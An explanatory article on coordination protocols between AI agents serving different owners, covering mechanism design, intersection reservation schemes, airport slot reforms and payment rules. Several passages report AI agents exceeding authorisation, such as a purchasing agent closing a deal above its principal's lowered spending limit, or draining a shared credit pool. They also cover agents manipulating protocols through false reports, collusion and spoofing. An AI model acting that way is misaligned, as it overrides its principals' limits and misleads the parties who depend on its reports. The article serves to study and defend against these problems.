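# Coordination protocols between AI agents serving different principals

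## Agents, principals and shared resources

A coordination protocol is a set of rules by which software agents acting for different owners share something that they cannot all have at once. For example, suppose a driverless taxi from one fleet and a driverless delivery van from another approach a crossroads on different roads, and both would reach the middle during the same two seconds. Whichever vehicle gives way loses about four seconds, because it has to brake and speed up again. The taxi has a passenger with a train to catch, and its company estimates that the delay would cost it 60 cents. The van is ahead of schedule, so the same delay would cost its company only 20 cents. Neither company knows the other's figure, and neither has much reason to trust what the other reports.

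*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes a case with the same structure as the road example. Between four and sixteen researchers each give a queue of jobs to an AI agent, and overnight all the agents draw on one budget of tokens, the units in which providers meter a language model's work. The budget is too small for all the jobs. The tokens correspond to the two seconds in the road example, and the importance of a job to the passenger's train.

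Agents can drain a shared budget for hours before anybody notices, whereas a conflict between two cars over the same spot is obvious at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a team of agents that share a fixed daily pool of credits for a paid software service. No single agent has a reason to limit its use, so the credits run out well before the reset, and work stops even for the agents that used few.

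Four terms describe both cases. A principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for, here the taxi company. The agent is the software that drives and negotiates for the company. The figure of 60 cents is private information, because the taxi company knows it and nobody else can look it up. A report is whatever the agent tells the protocol about that figure, true or false. In the economics literature, "principal" often has another meaning. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025), for instance, the principal is the party that designs the rules and collects the reports. At the crossroads, that would be the road operator.

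### One owner or several

If the taxi company also owned the van, it could instruct both agents to keep the fleet's total cost of delay as low as possible, and the van would wait. Neither agent would have a motive to lie, because the company would bear the cost of delaying its other vehicle. Game theorists call this a team game. It can still be hard, because the right figures have to reach the right place in time.

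When the car and the van have different owners, nobody can give both of them that instruction. The taxi company cannot write it into the van's software or check that it is there. If the company writes it only into its own car, that car will give way to any van that reports a cost of 61 cents. Reid and colleagues likewise argue that, with shared resources in general, agents told to respect a limit soon lose out to those that take all they can. The companies may also disagree about what the total is, since part of their dispute is how much a missed train matters compared with a late parcel.

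One alternative to separate agents is to give all the work to a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users. Paliskara and colleagues compare the two arrangements. A coordinator can pursue one objective, but it still learns how urgent a job is from the person who wants it done, and that person can exaggerate. The owners also have to agree on who runs the coordinator.

Common ownership does not guarantee that an agent will do what its principal wants. Reid and colleagues describe a specification-execution gap, where the principal means one thing by an instruction and the agent acts on another reading of it. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, go further and treat the agent's preferences and abilities as unknown, so the rules have to give the agent itself a reason to be honest and to obey. ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026), the plan of a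 British public research funder, argues instead that work on coordination can proceed separately from work on alignment, even with "misaligned" agents.

Each view seems right about a different kind of defence. A camera that detects a falsely reported position works equally well whether the company or its misbehaving software is to blame, but a charge that makes lying unprofitable works only if the agent takes its principal's costs into account. The classical theory described next assumes that agents do.

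### Games, mechanisms and truthful reports

With no rule, each car can go or wait. If both go they crash, and if both wait they lose time and face the same choice again. In the two obvious stable outcomes, one car goes and the other waits. Each is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. For example, if the taxi is certain to go, the van can't do better than to wait. In another equilibrium, each car goes with some probability, which leaves a chance of a crash. The theory therefore narrows the possible outcomes, but it doesn't determine which car goes first or favor the taxi.

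The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* describes a mechanism as a rule that assigns an outcome to every collection of messages from the participants. At the crossroads, the messages are reports of what a delay would cost, and the outcome is an order of crossing, perhaps with payments.

Under the most natural rule, each car reports its cost of delay, up to one dollar, and the car with the higher report goes first. A coin toss settles ties, and nobody pays anything. Reporting a dollar is then a dominant strategy, meaning it does at least as well as any alternative whatever the other agents do, because a higher report never lowers a car's chance of going first. Both cars therefore report a dollar, and the coin toss makes each wait half the time. The expected loss is 40 cents, compared with 20 cents if the van always waited.

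The operator could skip the reports and just toss the coin. That mechanism is strategy-proof, meaning that no agent can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report, because neither car's report affects the outcome. Strategy-proofness is therefore easy to achieve if the designer requires nothing else, but the expected loss here is still 40 cents.

Designers usually ask for at least two more things. One is efficiency, which means choosing the allocation with the highest total value to the principals, based on their true values rather than the ones they report. At the crossroads, the efficient order is to let the taxi go first. Adding up values requires a common unit such as money. Without one, economists use a weaker test, Pareto efficiency, which rules out only outcomes that could be improved for somebody without making anyone else worse off. Both crossing orders pass this test, because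 switching from either one to the other would delay one of the cars, so it doesn't help the road operator choose between them.

A second condition is individual rationality, which means that no agent does worse by taking part than by staying out. For example, suppose a van outside the protocol must stop and look for a gap, which takes six seconds and costs its company 30 cents. If the protocol makes the van wait four seconds, the cost is 20 cents and the company will join. If the protocol also charges a fee of 15 cents, the total rises to 35 cents and the company is better off staying out. A strict version of the condition must hold in every possible case, while a looser one must hold only on average, given what the agent knows about its own needs when it decides whether to join.

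These aims conflict. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if agents may have any preferences, a deterministic rule with at least three possible outcomes is strategy-proof only if it is a dictatorship, in which one agent always gets its favourite outcome. Designers can avoid this result by making assumptions about preferences. It is fairly safe to assume that every car's agent prefers to cross sooner and that every company prefers to pay less. Under assumptions of that sort, the VCG (Vickrey–Clarke–Groves) mechanism, which charges each agent for the loss it causes the others, is both strategy-proof and efficient.

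The revelation principle implies that if a procedure gives every car a dominant strategy, even one with rounds of offers and counter-offers, the designer can get the same outcome by simply asking each car for its true cost. The designer writes a program that takes the cost each car reports and plays the car's best strategy in the original procedure on its behalf. A car gains nothing by lying to the program, because that strategy already includes any profitable bluffing.

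The principle has drawbacks in practice. The program must do all the computation, and each company must disclose its private figures in full. A taxi company may well object to telling a road operator what its passengers' time is worth.

### Manipulation, collusion and spoofing

Attacks on a protocol differ in who carries them out and in what, if anything, is false.

| Threat | Who acts | What is false | At the crossroads |
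|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | One agent | Its report of its principal's needs, or an argument it uses to persuade others | The van reports a delay cost of 70 cents |
| Collusion | Several agents together | Sometimes nothing | The two fleets agree to keep each other's charges down |
| Spoofing | Any sender, including an outsider | The sender's identity or physical state | A car broadcasts a position 50 metres ahead of its real one, or passes itself off as an ambulance |

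Spoofing differs from manipulation in that somebody else could measure what the agent is lying about. A roadside camera can show that a car's reported position is false, but no instrument can show what four seconds are worth to the taxi company. Evidence is therefore the natural defence against spoofing, while a defence against manipulation needs incentives that make lying unprofitable. An arrival time falls somewhere in between because a sensor can check the speed and position it partly depends on, but not what the car intends to do next.

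A defence against one threat can fail to protect against the others. A digital signature, for example, is a cryptographic mark on a message that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anybody can verify. It shows which key-holder sent the message and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't show that the content is true, so the van's signature on its claim of 70 cents would be valid even if the claim were false. Reid and colleagues propose that companies sign the records of their agents' actions, but they note that a signature proves only that the company has committed itself to the record, not that the action took place.

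Strategy-proofness has a similar gap, since its definition covers only one agent changing its report at a time. Under the VCG mechanism, the taxi goes first and pays 20 cents, the cost that its crossing imposes on the van. Neither car can gain by lying on its own. But if the van's company agrees to report a cost of zero, the taxi pays nothing, and its company can pay the van's company 10 cents afterwards. Both companies are then 10 cents better off, and the road operator loses 20. Auction theorists call such a group a bidding ring, and its members may all be companies that would have reported truthfully on their own. A stronger property, group strategy-proofness, rules out joint misreports that leave every member of a group better off, but the VCG mechanism lacks it. Even group strategy-proofness covers only reports, so it does not rule out two sellers' agents both holding their prices high,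 which involves no false statement.

A participant can also get around incentives with a Sybil attack, in which it poses as several participants. The coin toss was strategy-proof for two cars, but if the van's company enters its one van under three names and the operator draws a name at random, the van's chance of going first rises from one half to three quarters. The company does not have to lie about its costs, because the draw does not require anyone to report them. Identity checks would stop this attack but not the ring. They might even help the ring, since partners who can recognise each other can also punish whoever breaks the deal.

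### The parts of a protocol

Because the defences do not substitute for one another, a working protocol needs several, and they come into play in a definite order.

Before a car can request anything, the protocol has to handle admission and identity by establishing that it is one car and that a company is accountable for it. Reid and colleagues want every agent tied to a principal that any counterparty can verify. Admission also covers what the agent is authorized to do, and the agent's information about this can go out of date. In their example, a purchasing agent looks up its spending limit once, at the start of a negotiation lasting several days. Its principal lowers the limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through, and the agent closes the deal at a price above the new limit.

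The next stage is checking claims. Physical claims can be checked using cameras, radar and comparisons with what other cars observe, though ARIA still lists how an agent can verify that a sensor reading is authentic among the problems it wants to fund. Some claims about money or permissions are easier to check cleanly. For example, with the right cryptography, an agent can prove that its principal has enough funds for a purchase without disclosing the balance. Claims about need mostly can't be checked at this stage, so the protocol has to deal with them in the next one.

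The next stage, allocation, can take two forms. A program can compute the result from the reports, as in reservation protocols, where an intersection manager grants each vehicle a time and a path. Or the agents can negotiate, which is more practical for a shared overnight budget than for a crossing where vehicles have only seconds. Negotiation can find compromises that a fixed rule would miss, such as delaying a job that can wait until morning. But it also lets agents influence the result through persuasion, and two companies' agents may honestly misunderstand each other if they use a word like "deadline" in different senses.

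Finally, the protocol needs enforcement, because the taxi may win the slot and then turn up late, leaving the crossroads empty while the van waits. When agents control whether they carry out the plan, charges based on the plan alone can no longer be relied on to reward truthful reporting, so the charges have to depend on what actually happened. This requires a trustworthy record, a procedure for disputes and a penalty such as a fine or suspension. A penalty cannot restore the four seconds the van lost. It can only discourage later offences, and only if the taxi company cannot return the next day under another name.

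## Reserving time in an intersection and misreporting it

Under a reservation protocol, a vehicle books time in an intersection before it arrives. *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) compares this to booking a hotel room. The guest gives an arrival time and length of stay, and the clerk says yes or no without explaining the hotel's policy. A program in each vehicle, called the driver agent, requests a reservation, and the intersection manager grants or refuses it under a policy that the vehicles never see. The operator can therefore change the policy without changing the messages, and can even have the manager imitate a traffic light or a stop sign.

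### From request to completion

Suppose the taxi is 150 metres from the crossroads and driving at 15 metres per second. Its driver agent sends a Request with the taxi's arrival time (ten seconds from now), its arrival speed, the direction it will leave in, and physical details such as its size and how hard it can accelerate and brake.

The manager checks the request by simulating the crossing. Under Dresner and Stone's main policy, FCFS (first come, first served), it divides the intersection into a grid of tiles and moves a virtual taxi across it in small time steps, recording which tiles the taxi covers at each step. If another vehicle has already reserved one of those tiles for that moment, the manager refuses the request. Otherwise, it reserves the whole sequence for the taxi. The taxi and the van can therefore be in the intersection together, as long as they never need the same tile at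 once.

The policy runs this simulation at most twice. It first simulates a taxi accelerating to top speed as soon as it enters, and if that path conflicts with another reservation, it simulates a constant speed instead. It doesn't grant a constant-speed crossing to a vehicle that arrives at less than about 10 metres per second, because a slow vehicle would occupy its tiles for too long. The policy also leaves a margin around each vehicle in case the vehicle runs slightly early or late. The margin is wider on the outermost tiles, so that a fast van doesn't leave the intersection right behind a slow taxi and run into it.

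If the crossing is safe, the manager sends a Confirm containing a reservation number, the start time, the lanes in which the taxi must enter and leave, and the acceleration it must follow in between. The taxi may not enter without a Confirm. If the crossing isn't safe, the manager sends a Reject, which states how long the manager will ignore new requests from the taxi. The wait is half the time remaining until the proposed arrival, up to half a second. A vehicle that has already stopped at the line can ask again immediately, so it gets more chances than one that is still far away.

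Plans can change after a Confirm. If the taxi gets stuck behind a slower car and can't make its time, it sends a Cancel, and the manager frees the tiles. If it will be well ahead of time, it sends a Change-Request for an earlier slot and keeps the old one unless the manager grants the new one. Once across, it sends a Done, which can include its delay to help the manager measure how well the policy is working. The manager replies to Cancel and Done messages with an Acknowledge. It can also send an Emergency-Stop if something goes badly wrong in the intersection.

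A lost message delays the taxi but doesn't cause a collision. If the taxi receives no answer to its request, it has no reservation, so it slows down and sends the request again.

Dresner and Stone assume that vehicles can sign their messages, which exposes any corruption in transit, but they mostly trust the content. The question of honesty came up while they were fixing a problem in their early simulations. A car further back in a queue could reserve tiles that the car at the front needed. The front car then stayed put, the car behind had to cancel, and this could repeat many times. The manager could prevent this by refusing any car if the one ahead of it has no reservation, but it doesn't know which car is in front, and if it asked the cars for their positions, they could lie.

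The policy instead estimates each car's distance by multiplying its stated arrival speed by the time left until it arrives. After refusing a car, the policy also refuses cars in the same lane that seem to be further away, until it grants a request from that lane. The estimate still depends on figures that the cars supply, but Dresner and Stone write that the cars have "no incentive to misrepresent" them.

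This is plausible within a single lane, because an early reservation is useless to a car stuck behind another. It's less plausible for cars on different roads. FCFS favours whoever asks first, and the protocol has no penalty for cancelled or unused reservations, so a taxi that isn't sure when it will arrive has a reason to reserve an early time and correct it later. In the meantime, the manager turns away vehicles that could have used the tiles. Penalising unused reservations would discourage this.

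Posing as an emergency vehicle is a more obvious temptation. In an extended version of the protocol, each request includes a yes-or-no entry for whether the vehicle is an ambulance or fire engine on a call. While an emergency vehicle is approaching, the manager grants reservations only to vehicles in that vehicle's lane. Any car could send a "yes", and Dresner and Stone note that a real system would need a safeguard such as a secret key.

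### Delays in simulation

Dresner and Stone measure delay as the travel time an intersection adds compared with driving at the speed limit throughout. Their first experiments used a simple simulator with one lane in each direction and no turning, and compared reservations with traffic lights on fixed cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds. When about one vehicle arrived every second, traffic exceeded the capacity of all the lights and the queues kept growing. A reservation system with a grid of only two by two tiles still added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip.

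How well the system works depends on the grid, though. With the whole intersection as a single tile, it broke down in heavy traffic. Vehicles in this simulator couldn't accelerate while crossing, so a car that had slowed down held the tile for longer, which forced the next car to slow down even more, until nothing moved. But a finer grid isn't always better. With two lanes in each direction, a three-by-three grid did worse than a two-by-two grid, because cars travelling in opposite directions on parallel paths both needed the middle row.

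The full version of the simulator had three lanes in each direction, a 24-by-24 grid, and cars that could turn and accelerate. Average delay under FCFS reached about 0.35 seconds in the heaviest traffic. As a benchmark, Dresner and Stone let cars drive through each other, and FCFS was never more than a second slower than that. A version that made every car stop first, as at a stop sign, was about three seconds slower than the benchmark even in light traffic.

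They summarize this as cutting delay by two orders of magnitude. That is too much to expect on a real road, because the traffic lights in the comparison ran on fixed cycles and every vehicle was driven by a computer that followed the protocol.

Human drivers can't make reservations, so under pure FCFS they would never get a green light. Dresner and Stone therefore tested a hybrid in which people obey ordinary lights, while automated vehicles may also cross on red if they hold a reservation. Delays fell as the share of human drivers fell, but the sharpest drop came from a light pattern that turns only one lane green at a time. That pattern works well only when fewer than about 10% of drivers are human, so most of the reduction in delay would come late in the transition to automated vehicles.

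All these figures come from simulation. *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2024) extends the scheme but still assumes a future road network where every vehicle is autonomous and can communicate with the intersection. It is unclear whether any reservation-based intersection has opened to public traffic as of 2026.

### A game between two vehicles

The simulated vehicles all asked for the time when they expected to arrive. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (Sayin, Lin and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when vehicles choose their requests strategically.

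In this model, each car has two pieces of private information. Its earliest time is the soonest it can cross. Its desired time is when it would cross with the least discomfort, without having to speed up or slow down much. A car's discomfort depends only on the size of the gap between its desired time and the time it gets, so being two steps early is as bad as being two steps late. This fits a passenger who dislikes hard acceleration better than one with a train to catch. Each extra step of deviation adds more discomfort than the last, as it would if discomfort were the square of the gap.

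Each car reports a single time to the intersection manager. Dresner and Stone's manager handles requests one by one as they come in, but here the manager looks at both reports together, and "first" refers to the earlier requested time. If car 1 reports *r*₁ and car 2 reports a later time *r*₂, the crossing times are

*t*₁ = *r*₁ and *t*₂ = max(*r*₂, *r*₁ + *δ* + Δ),

where *δ* is the time a crossing takes and Δ is the length of one time step. In words, the car with the earlier report crosses exactly when it asked to, and the other crosses when it asked to or as soon as the intersection is free, whichever is later. A coin toss settles ties.

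Sayin and colleagues also assume that regulations require each car to cross at exactly its assigned time. Without this rule, a car still some way off could report that it wanted to cross immediately, and the other car would have to wait for it.

For example, suppose car 1 wants to cross at 10 and car 2 at 11. Either could arrive as early as 5, a crossing takes 4 steps, and time moves in steps of 1. The second car to cross must then start at least 5 steps after the first. With squared costs, three pairs of reports lead to these results:

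| Report of car 1 | Report of car 2 | Car 1 crosses | Car 2 crosses | Cost to car 1 | Cost to car 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (honest) | 11 (honest) | 10 | 15 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 (honest) | 9 | 14 | 9 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 8 | 9 | 8 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

If both cars are honest, car 2 crosses four steps late. It can do better by reporting 9, which puts it first and only two steps early. This pushes car 1 back to 14, so car 1 has a reason to report 8 and go first again. Car 2 then crosses at 13 and has no better option. Reporting 7 would put it first but four steps early, for a penalty of 16, and reporting 8 would lead to a coin toss with an expected penalty of 6.5. Car 1 can't do better either, because it risks losing a coin toss if it reports 9 and goes second if it reports later.

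Reports of 8 and 9 are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the only one in which neither car picks its report at random. This agrees with the paper's formula for cases where both cars can arrive early enough, as here. The first car's report must be at least its own desired time minus half the crossing time (10 − 2 = 8) and below the other car's desired time minus half the crossing time (11 − 2 = 9), and the second car reports one step later. Car 2 doesn't expect to cross at 9, but reports it as a threat, because if it reported its true time of 11, car 1 would go back to reporting 10.

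The total cost in equilibrium is half the total under honest reporting. FCFS never schedules a car before the time it reports, so when both cars are honest, the car with the later desired time makes the whole adjustment. With strategic reports, each car deviates by two steps, and under squared costs two small deviations add up to less than one large one. No schedule with the required gap of 5 steps has a lower total. Car 1 is still worse off than under honesty, since its cost rises from 0 to 4. The saving depends on squaring the deviations. If each step added 1 to the cost, both schedules would total 4.

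A small change to the example makes misreporting harmful. If car 1 can't arrive before 10 and everything else stays the same, it can no longer get in front of a car that reports 9. In equilibrium, car 2 reports 9 and crosses first, car 1 crosses at 14, and the total cost is 20 instead of the 16 that honest reports would give. Whether strategic reporting helps or hurts therefore depends on the cars' earliest arrival times, which the manager doesn't know.

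Sayin and colleagues prove that the game always has at least one equilibrium in which no car randomises its report, but it can have several, and the cars may prefer different ones. Suppose the desired times are 10 and 13. Honest reports are now an equilibrium, with crossings at 10 and 15 and a total cost of 4. Reports of 9 and 10 are also an equilibrium, with crossings at 9 and 14 and a total cost of 2. Car 1 prefers the honest equilibrium and car 2 prefers the other. If each car reports according to the equilibrium it prefers, both report 10, and the coin toss gives them an expected total cost of 19.

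### A program that reports for the vehicles

Sayin and colleagues propose a mechanism that chooses the cars' reports for them, so that they don't have to guess. Each car gives a program its earliest and desired times. The program finds the pairs of reports that would be equilibria, picks the pair that is best for the two cars combined, and submits it to the intersection manager. In the original example, where both cars can arrive by 5, it should submit 8 and 9.

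The paper's table of formulas gives a slightly different answer for this case. It starts from an ideal schedule with a gap of 4 steps between the cars, without the extra step that FCFS adds. The ideal time for car 1 is then 8.5, which isn't a whole step, so the program picks 8 or 9 at random as car 1's report, and car 2 reports one step later. But reports of 9 and 10 aren't an equilibrium, because car 2 would cross at 14, at a cost of 9, and could lower its expected cost to 6.5 by also reporting 9.

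A more serious problem is that a car can gain by lying about when it can arrive, although Sayin and colleagues claim that the mechanism is strategy-proof. Suppose that car 2 can't arrive before 10, while car 1 can still arrive by 5. Two pairs of reports are now equilibria. Reports of 8 and 9 have a total cost of 8, and reports of 9 and 10 have a total cost of 10. A program that minimises the total picks 8 and 9, which gives car 1 a cost of 4. But if car 1 falsely claims that it can't arrive before 9, only the second pair remains, and car 1 crosses at 9 with a cost of 1. The same lie also helps car 1 under the paper's table, where it lowers the car's expected cost from 2.5 to 1.

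Sayin and colleagues base their claim on the revelation principle, but the version that would guarantee strategy-proofness requires each car to have a dominant strategy in the original game. Neither car has one here. Car 1, for example, should report 8 if car 2 reports 9, and 10 if car 2 reports 11. In an equilibrium, a car can't gain by changing its own report while the other car's report stays fixed. But when car 1 lies to the program, the program changes both reports, so the equilibrium doesn't rule out a gain. A roadside sensor might expose this lie, but not a lie about a car's desired time.

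The model also has only two vehicles. Sayin and colleagues regard it as a guide for extending the analysis to more, but a real intersection has queues on several approaches, and each additional car adds cases the program must handle.

Another limit is that both cars have the same cost function, which lets the program find the lowest-cost schedule without information on what a delay costs each car. Suppose car 1 is the taxi and car 2 the van, and a given deviation costs the taxi three times as much, as in the example of 60 and 20 cents. The cars' best reports don't change, so they still cross at 8 and 13, but the total cost is now 16, the same as if both had reported honestly. Crossing at 9 and 14 would cost only 12. To find that schedule, the manager would need to learn how much a deviation costs each car. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024)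 describes one approach, in which vehicles bid for reservations at auction.

Finally, all of this depends on the regulation that cars cross exactly when the manager tells them to. Car 2's threat of a 9 affects what car 1 does only because car 2 would have to carry it out. Real vehicles can't hit a time exactly, so Dresner and Stone add margins. Someone would also have to decide whether a late car had made a mistake or had booked a time it never meant to keep.

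### Arrival slots at US airports

Until 1998, airlines in the United States had a good reason to hide their true arrival times. When bad weather reduces the number of planes that can land at an airport, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs a ground delay program. It gives each incoming flight a later arrival slot and holds the plane at its departure airport until it's time to leave, because waiting on the ground is safer and uses less fuel than circling. Some airports have these programs often. Jensen (1999), in *Analysis of the Impact of Collaborative Ground Delay Programs*, counted 96 days with them at San Francisco in the first nine months of 1998.

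The FAA used to assign the slots with an algorithm called Grover-Jack, which ranked flights by the most recent estimate of their arrival time, based on information from the airlines. Suppose fog halves an airport's landing rate from 9:00 onwards. A flight due at 9:30 would then get a slot at about 10:00. Now suppose this flight needs a repair and can't arrive before 10:00. If the airline says nothing, the flight lands at 10:00 and the repair causes no further delay. If the airline reports the repair, Grover-Jack ranks the flight with those due at 10:00, and it gets a slot at about 11:00.

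The industry called this the double penalty. *Assignment of Arrival Slots* (Schummer and Vohra, 2013) quotes the FAA's explanation that airlines would "simply not send in information" that would cost them money. The agency was therefore planning with figures it knew were unreliable.

The double penalty concerned delays, but airlines were also slow to report cancellations. A cancelled flight had no estimated arrival time with which to claim a slot, so the airline had little to gain from reporting the cancellation early. Ball, Hoffman and colleagues (2000), in *Collaborative Decision Making in Air Traffic Management*, report that before the reform, cancellation notices came on average after the flight's scheduled departure. By then it was often too late for another flight to use the slot. In a 1996 memo quoted by Schummer and Vohra, the Department of Transportation asked whether the system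 could detect an airline that "sits on a slot" it didn't plan to use, and raised the possibility that airlines might invent flights to hold slots.

The first part of the solution that the FAA and the airlines worked out together, Ration by Schedule, ranks flights by their originally scheduled arrival instead of the latest estimate. In the fog example, the flight gets the 10:00 slot whether or not the airline mentions the repair. As with the coin toss at the crossroads, nothing the airline reports that day affects the flight's rank. But the rule can do better than a coin toss, because airlines publish their schedules weeks ahead. Cars have no such schedule, so a road operator couldn't simply copy the rule.

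Under the new rules, an airline also keeps the slot of a flight it cancels and may use it for another of its flights. If none of its flights can arrive in time, an algorithm called Compression moves other flights up to fill the gap and gives the airline a later slot it can use.

Jensen illustrates the procedure with 11 flights of three airlines, A, B and C, at an airport that can land one plane every ten minutes. Ration by Schedule gives the flights slots from 7:00 to 8:40, with a total delay of 320 minutes, of which 70 fall on A. A then cancels its 7:00 flight and moves two later flights up, which reduces its delay to 10 minutes but leaves its 8:00 slot empty. A can't use that slot for its last flight, which is scheduled to land at 8:40 and can't arrive before 8:30. Compression moves one of C's flights into the 8:00 slot, and the flights behind it move up by one slot each. A's last flight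 gets the 8:30 slot, which eliminates A's delay, and the total delay falls to 220 minutes. If A had not reported the empty slot, its last flight would have landed ten minutes later.

The new system started at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998, and the FAA extended it to all major US airports that September. At San Francisco, cancellation notices arrived on average 49 minutes after a flight's original estimated departure time without the reform and 44 minutes before that time with it, according to NEXTOR (2019), a research centre run by universities, industry and the FAA. Better incentives probably don't explain the whole 93-minute change, because the reform also brought a new data network and new software. *Enhancements to the FAA Ground-Delay Program Under Collaborative Decision Making*, an account by people who worked on the project, lists both real-time data exchange and the new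 algorithms among the main improvements.

Schummer and Vohra later proved that under Compression, an airline that misreports when its flights are able to arrive can't get some of them to land earlier without making others land later. But an airline can sometimes do better by hiding a cancellation, even though reporting one looks much like reporting a very long delay. It holds on to the slot it can't use, for instance by filling it with a dummy flight.

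Part of the difficulty is unavoidable. *Incentives in Landing Slot Problems* (Schummer and Abizada, 2017) proves that under any rule that is Pareto efficient and leaves no airline worse off than under its initial slots, an airline can sometimes gain by destroying a slot it owns. In the proof, a trade would benefit airlines A and B but harm airline C, and A and B each have a spare slot that could compensate C. If A destroys its spare slot, B has to compensate C alone, and A benefits from the trade without giving C anything.

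Schummer and Abizada therefore settle for a weaker form of efficiency, which requires only that no slot stays empty while a flight could move up into it. Their alternative to Compression first lets each airline keep those of its own slots that its flights can best use. It then offers the remaining slots to other airlines in a fixed order of priority. An airline that accepts a better slot may release one it already held, and the procedure then offers that slot too. Under this rule, an airline never gains by delaying its report of a cancellation, and each cancellation leaves every remaining flight with a slot at least as good as before.

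The rule still isn't fully strategy-proof. Schummer and Abizada count an airline as better off if the gain to one of its flights outweighs the loss to another, a more realistic test than the one Compression passes. They prove that by this test an airline can sometimes gain by deliberately delaying a flight. This holds for every rule that fills the usable slots, protects the airlines' initial positions, lets each airline rearrange its own flights and doesn't require airlines to report their delay costs.

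## Charging for priority in money or credits

An intersection manager can send the most urgent vehicle first only if it learns how urgent each vehicle's trip is, and vehicles will exaggerate their urgency if doing so is free. The VCG mechanism makes exaggeration expensive by charging more for an earlier place in the order.

Suppose cars A, B and C reach a crossroads at the same moment on different roads, and only one car can cross in each time slot. Every slot of waiting costs A 5 cents, B 3 cents and C 1 cent. If all three report these figures, they cross in the order A, B, C, which minimizes the total cost of waiting. Each car then pays for the waiting it causes the others. Without A, both B and C would cross one slot sooner, so A pays 3 + 1 = 4 cents. B pays 1 cent because it delays only C, and C pays nothing because it delays nobody.

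The table shows what each car would lose in each place if the other two reported honestly. The first number is the loss from waiting and the second is the payment.

| Car | Loss per slot | Crosses first | Crosses second | Crosses third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| B | 3 | 0 + 6 = 6 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 6 + 0 = 6 |
| C | 1 | 0 + 8 = 8 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

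If A claims a cost of only 2 cents, it crosses second. It saves 3 cents on the payment but loses 5 by waiting, so its total cost rises from 4 cents to 6. If B claims 6 cents, it crosses first and its total cost also rises from 4 cents to 6.

In effect, each car faces a price list. For A, third place is free, second place costs 1 cent and first place costs 4 cents. A's report determines which place it gets, but the prices depend only on what B and C report. Moving up from third to second costs A 1 cent and saves it 5, and moving up to first costs another 3 cents and saves another 5. A car that reports honestly pays to move up a place only if the move is worth the extra price.

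The same argument works for any set of outcomes. Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms*, give the formulas for dividing up a resource, and they carry over to the crossroads. Let *v*ᵢ(*x*) be the value that agent *i* reports for outcome *x*, with losses as negative values, and let *V*₋ᵢ(*x*) be the sum of the values that all the other agents report. The mechanism chooses the outcome *x* with the highest *v*ᵢ(*x*) + *V*₋ᵢ(*x*) and charges agent *i*

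*p*ᵢ = *V*₋ᵢ(*y*) − *V*₋ᵢ(*x*),

where *y* is the outcome that would be best for the others if agent *i* weren't there. For car A, this is −1 − (−5) = 4.

If the agent's true value for the outcome is *u*ᵢ(*x*), what it has left after paying is

*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *p*ᵢ = [*u*ᵢ(*x*) + *V*₋ᵢ(*x*)] − *V*₋ᵢ(*y*).

The agent's report doesn't affect the last term, and it affects the part in brackets only through the choice of *x*. If the agent reports its true values, the mechanism chooses the *x* that maximizes this part. No lie can do better, whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

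One number per car is enough at the crossroads, because each slot of waiting is equally bad for a given car. For the researchers who share an overnight token budget, VCG would require each of them to report the value of every possible share. The Kelly mechanism is simpler: each agent chooses a payment and gets a share of the resource in proportion to it. Suppose the whole budget is worth $3 to one researcher and $1 to another, and the value of a share is proportional to its size. Total value is highest, at $3, when the first researcher gets everything. In the Nash equilibrium, the first researcher pays about 56 cents and gets three quarters of the budget, and the total value is $2.50.

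The Kelly mechanism achieves at least 75% of the highest possible value in equilibrium, if each extra unit is worth no more to an agent than the one before. Caragiannis and colleagues raise this guarantee as close to 100% as they like by making shares more sensitive to bids. But the guarantee fails at the extreme, where the highest bidder gets the whole resource. Their rules also rely on agents finding the equilibrium, while VCG does not.

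### What happens to the money

The three cars pay 5 cents in total, which under the plain VCG rule goes to someone outside the group, such as the road operator. If the operator returned the money in equal shares, B would have a reason to lie. By reporting 4.9 cents instead of 3, B would still cross second and pay 1 cent, but A's payment would rise from 4 cents to 5.9, which would raise B's share of the refund from about 1.7 cents to 2.3.

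A refund is safe if it doesn't depend on the recipient's own report. With three cars, the operator can refund each car the lower of the other two reports, so A and B get 1 cent each and C gets 3 cents. These refunds total 5 cents, and they equal the total payments for any three reports. Nobody does worse than under a random order, in which each car would wait one slot on average. A loses 3 cents instead of 5, B loses 3 either way, and C gains 1 cent instead of losing 1. But C now earns money by turning up, so people might send cars that have nowhere to go.

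This doesn't work for two cars. If the van reports a cost of zero, nobody pays anything, whatever the taxi reports, so there is nothing to refund. The van's refund therefore can't vary with the taxi's report, and the same reasoning applies to the taxi's refund. The two refunds must then be fixed amounts that add up to zero, so the 20 cents the taxi pays has to go to somebody else.

### Cars that arrive later

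In the example, every relevant car is present when the program sets the prices. Rey, Levin and Dixit (2020), in *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions*, study an intersection where cars keep arriving. Only the front car in each lane bids, it bids once, and the highest bidder always crosses next. While a car waits, others with higher bids may pull up in the empty lanes and cross before it.

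This can make exaggeration profitable. Suppose B expects newcomers to push it back, so that it would wait two slots instead of one. If the program bases its prices only on the cars present, second place still costs B 1 cent and first place 6. An honest B pays 1 cent and loses 6 by waiting, for a total of 7. If it claims a cost above 5 cents, it crosses at once and pays only 6. When Rey and colleagues simulated a million cars with prices of this kind, they also found that cars could lower their costs by over-reporting, although the paper's introduction warns of under-reporting.

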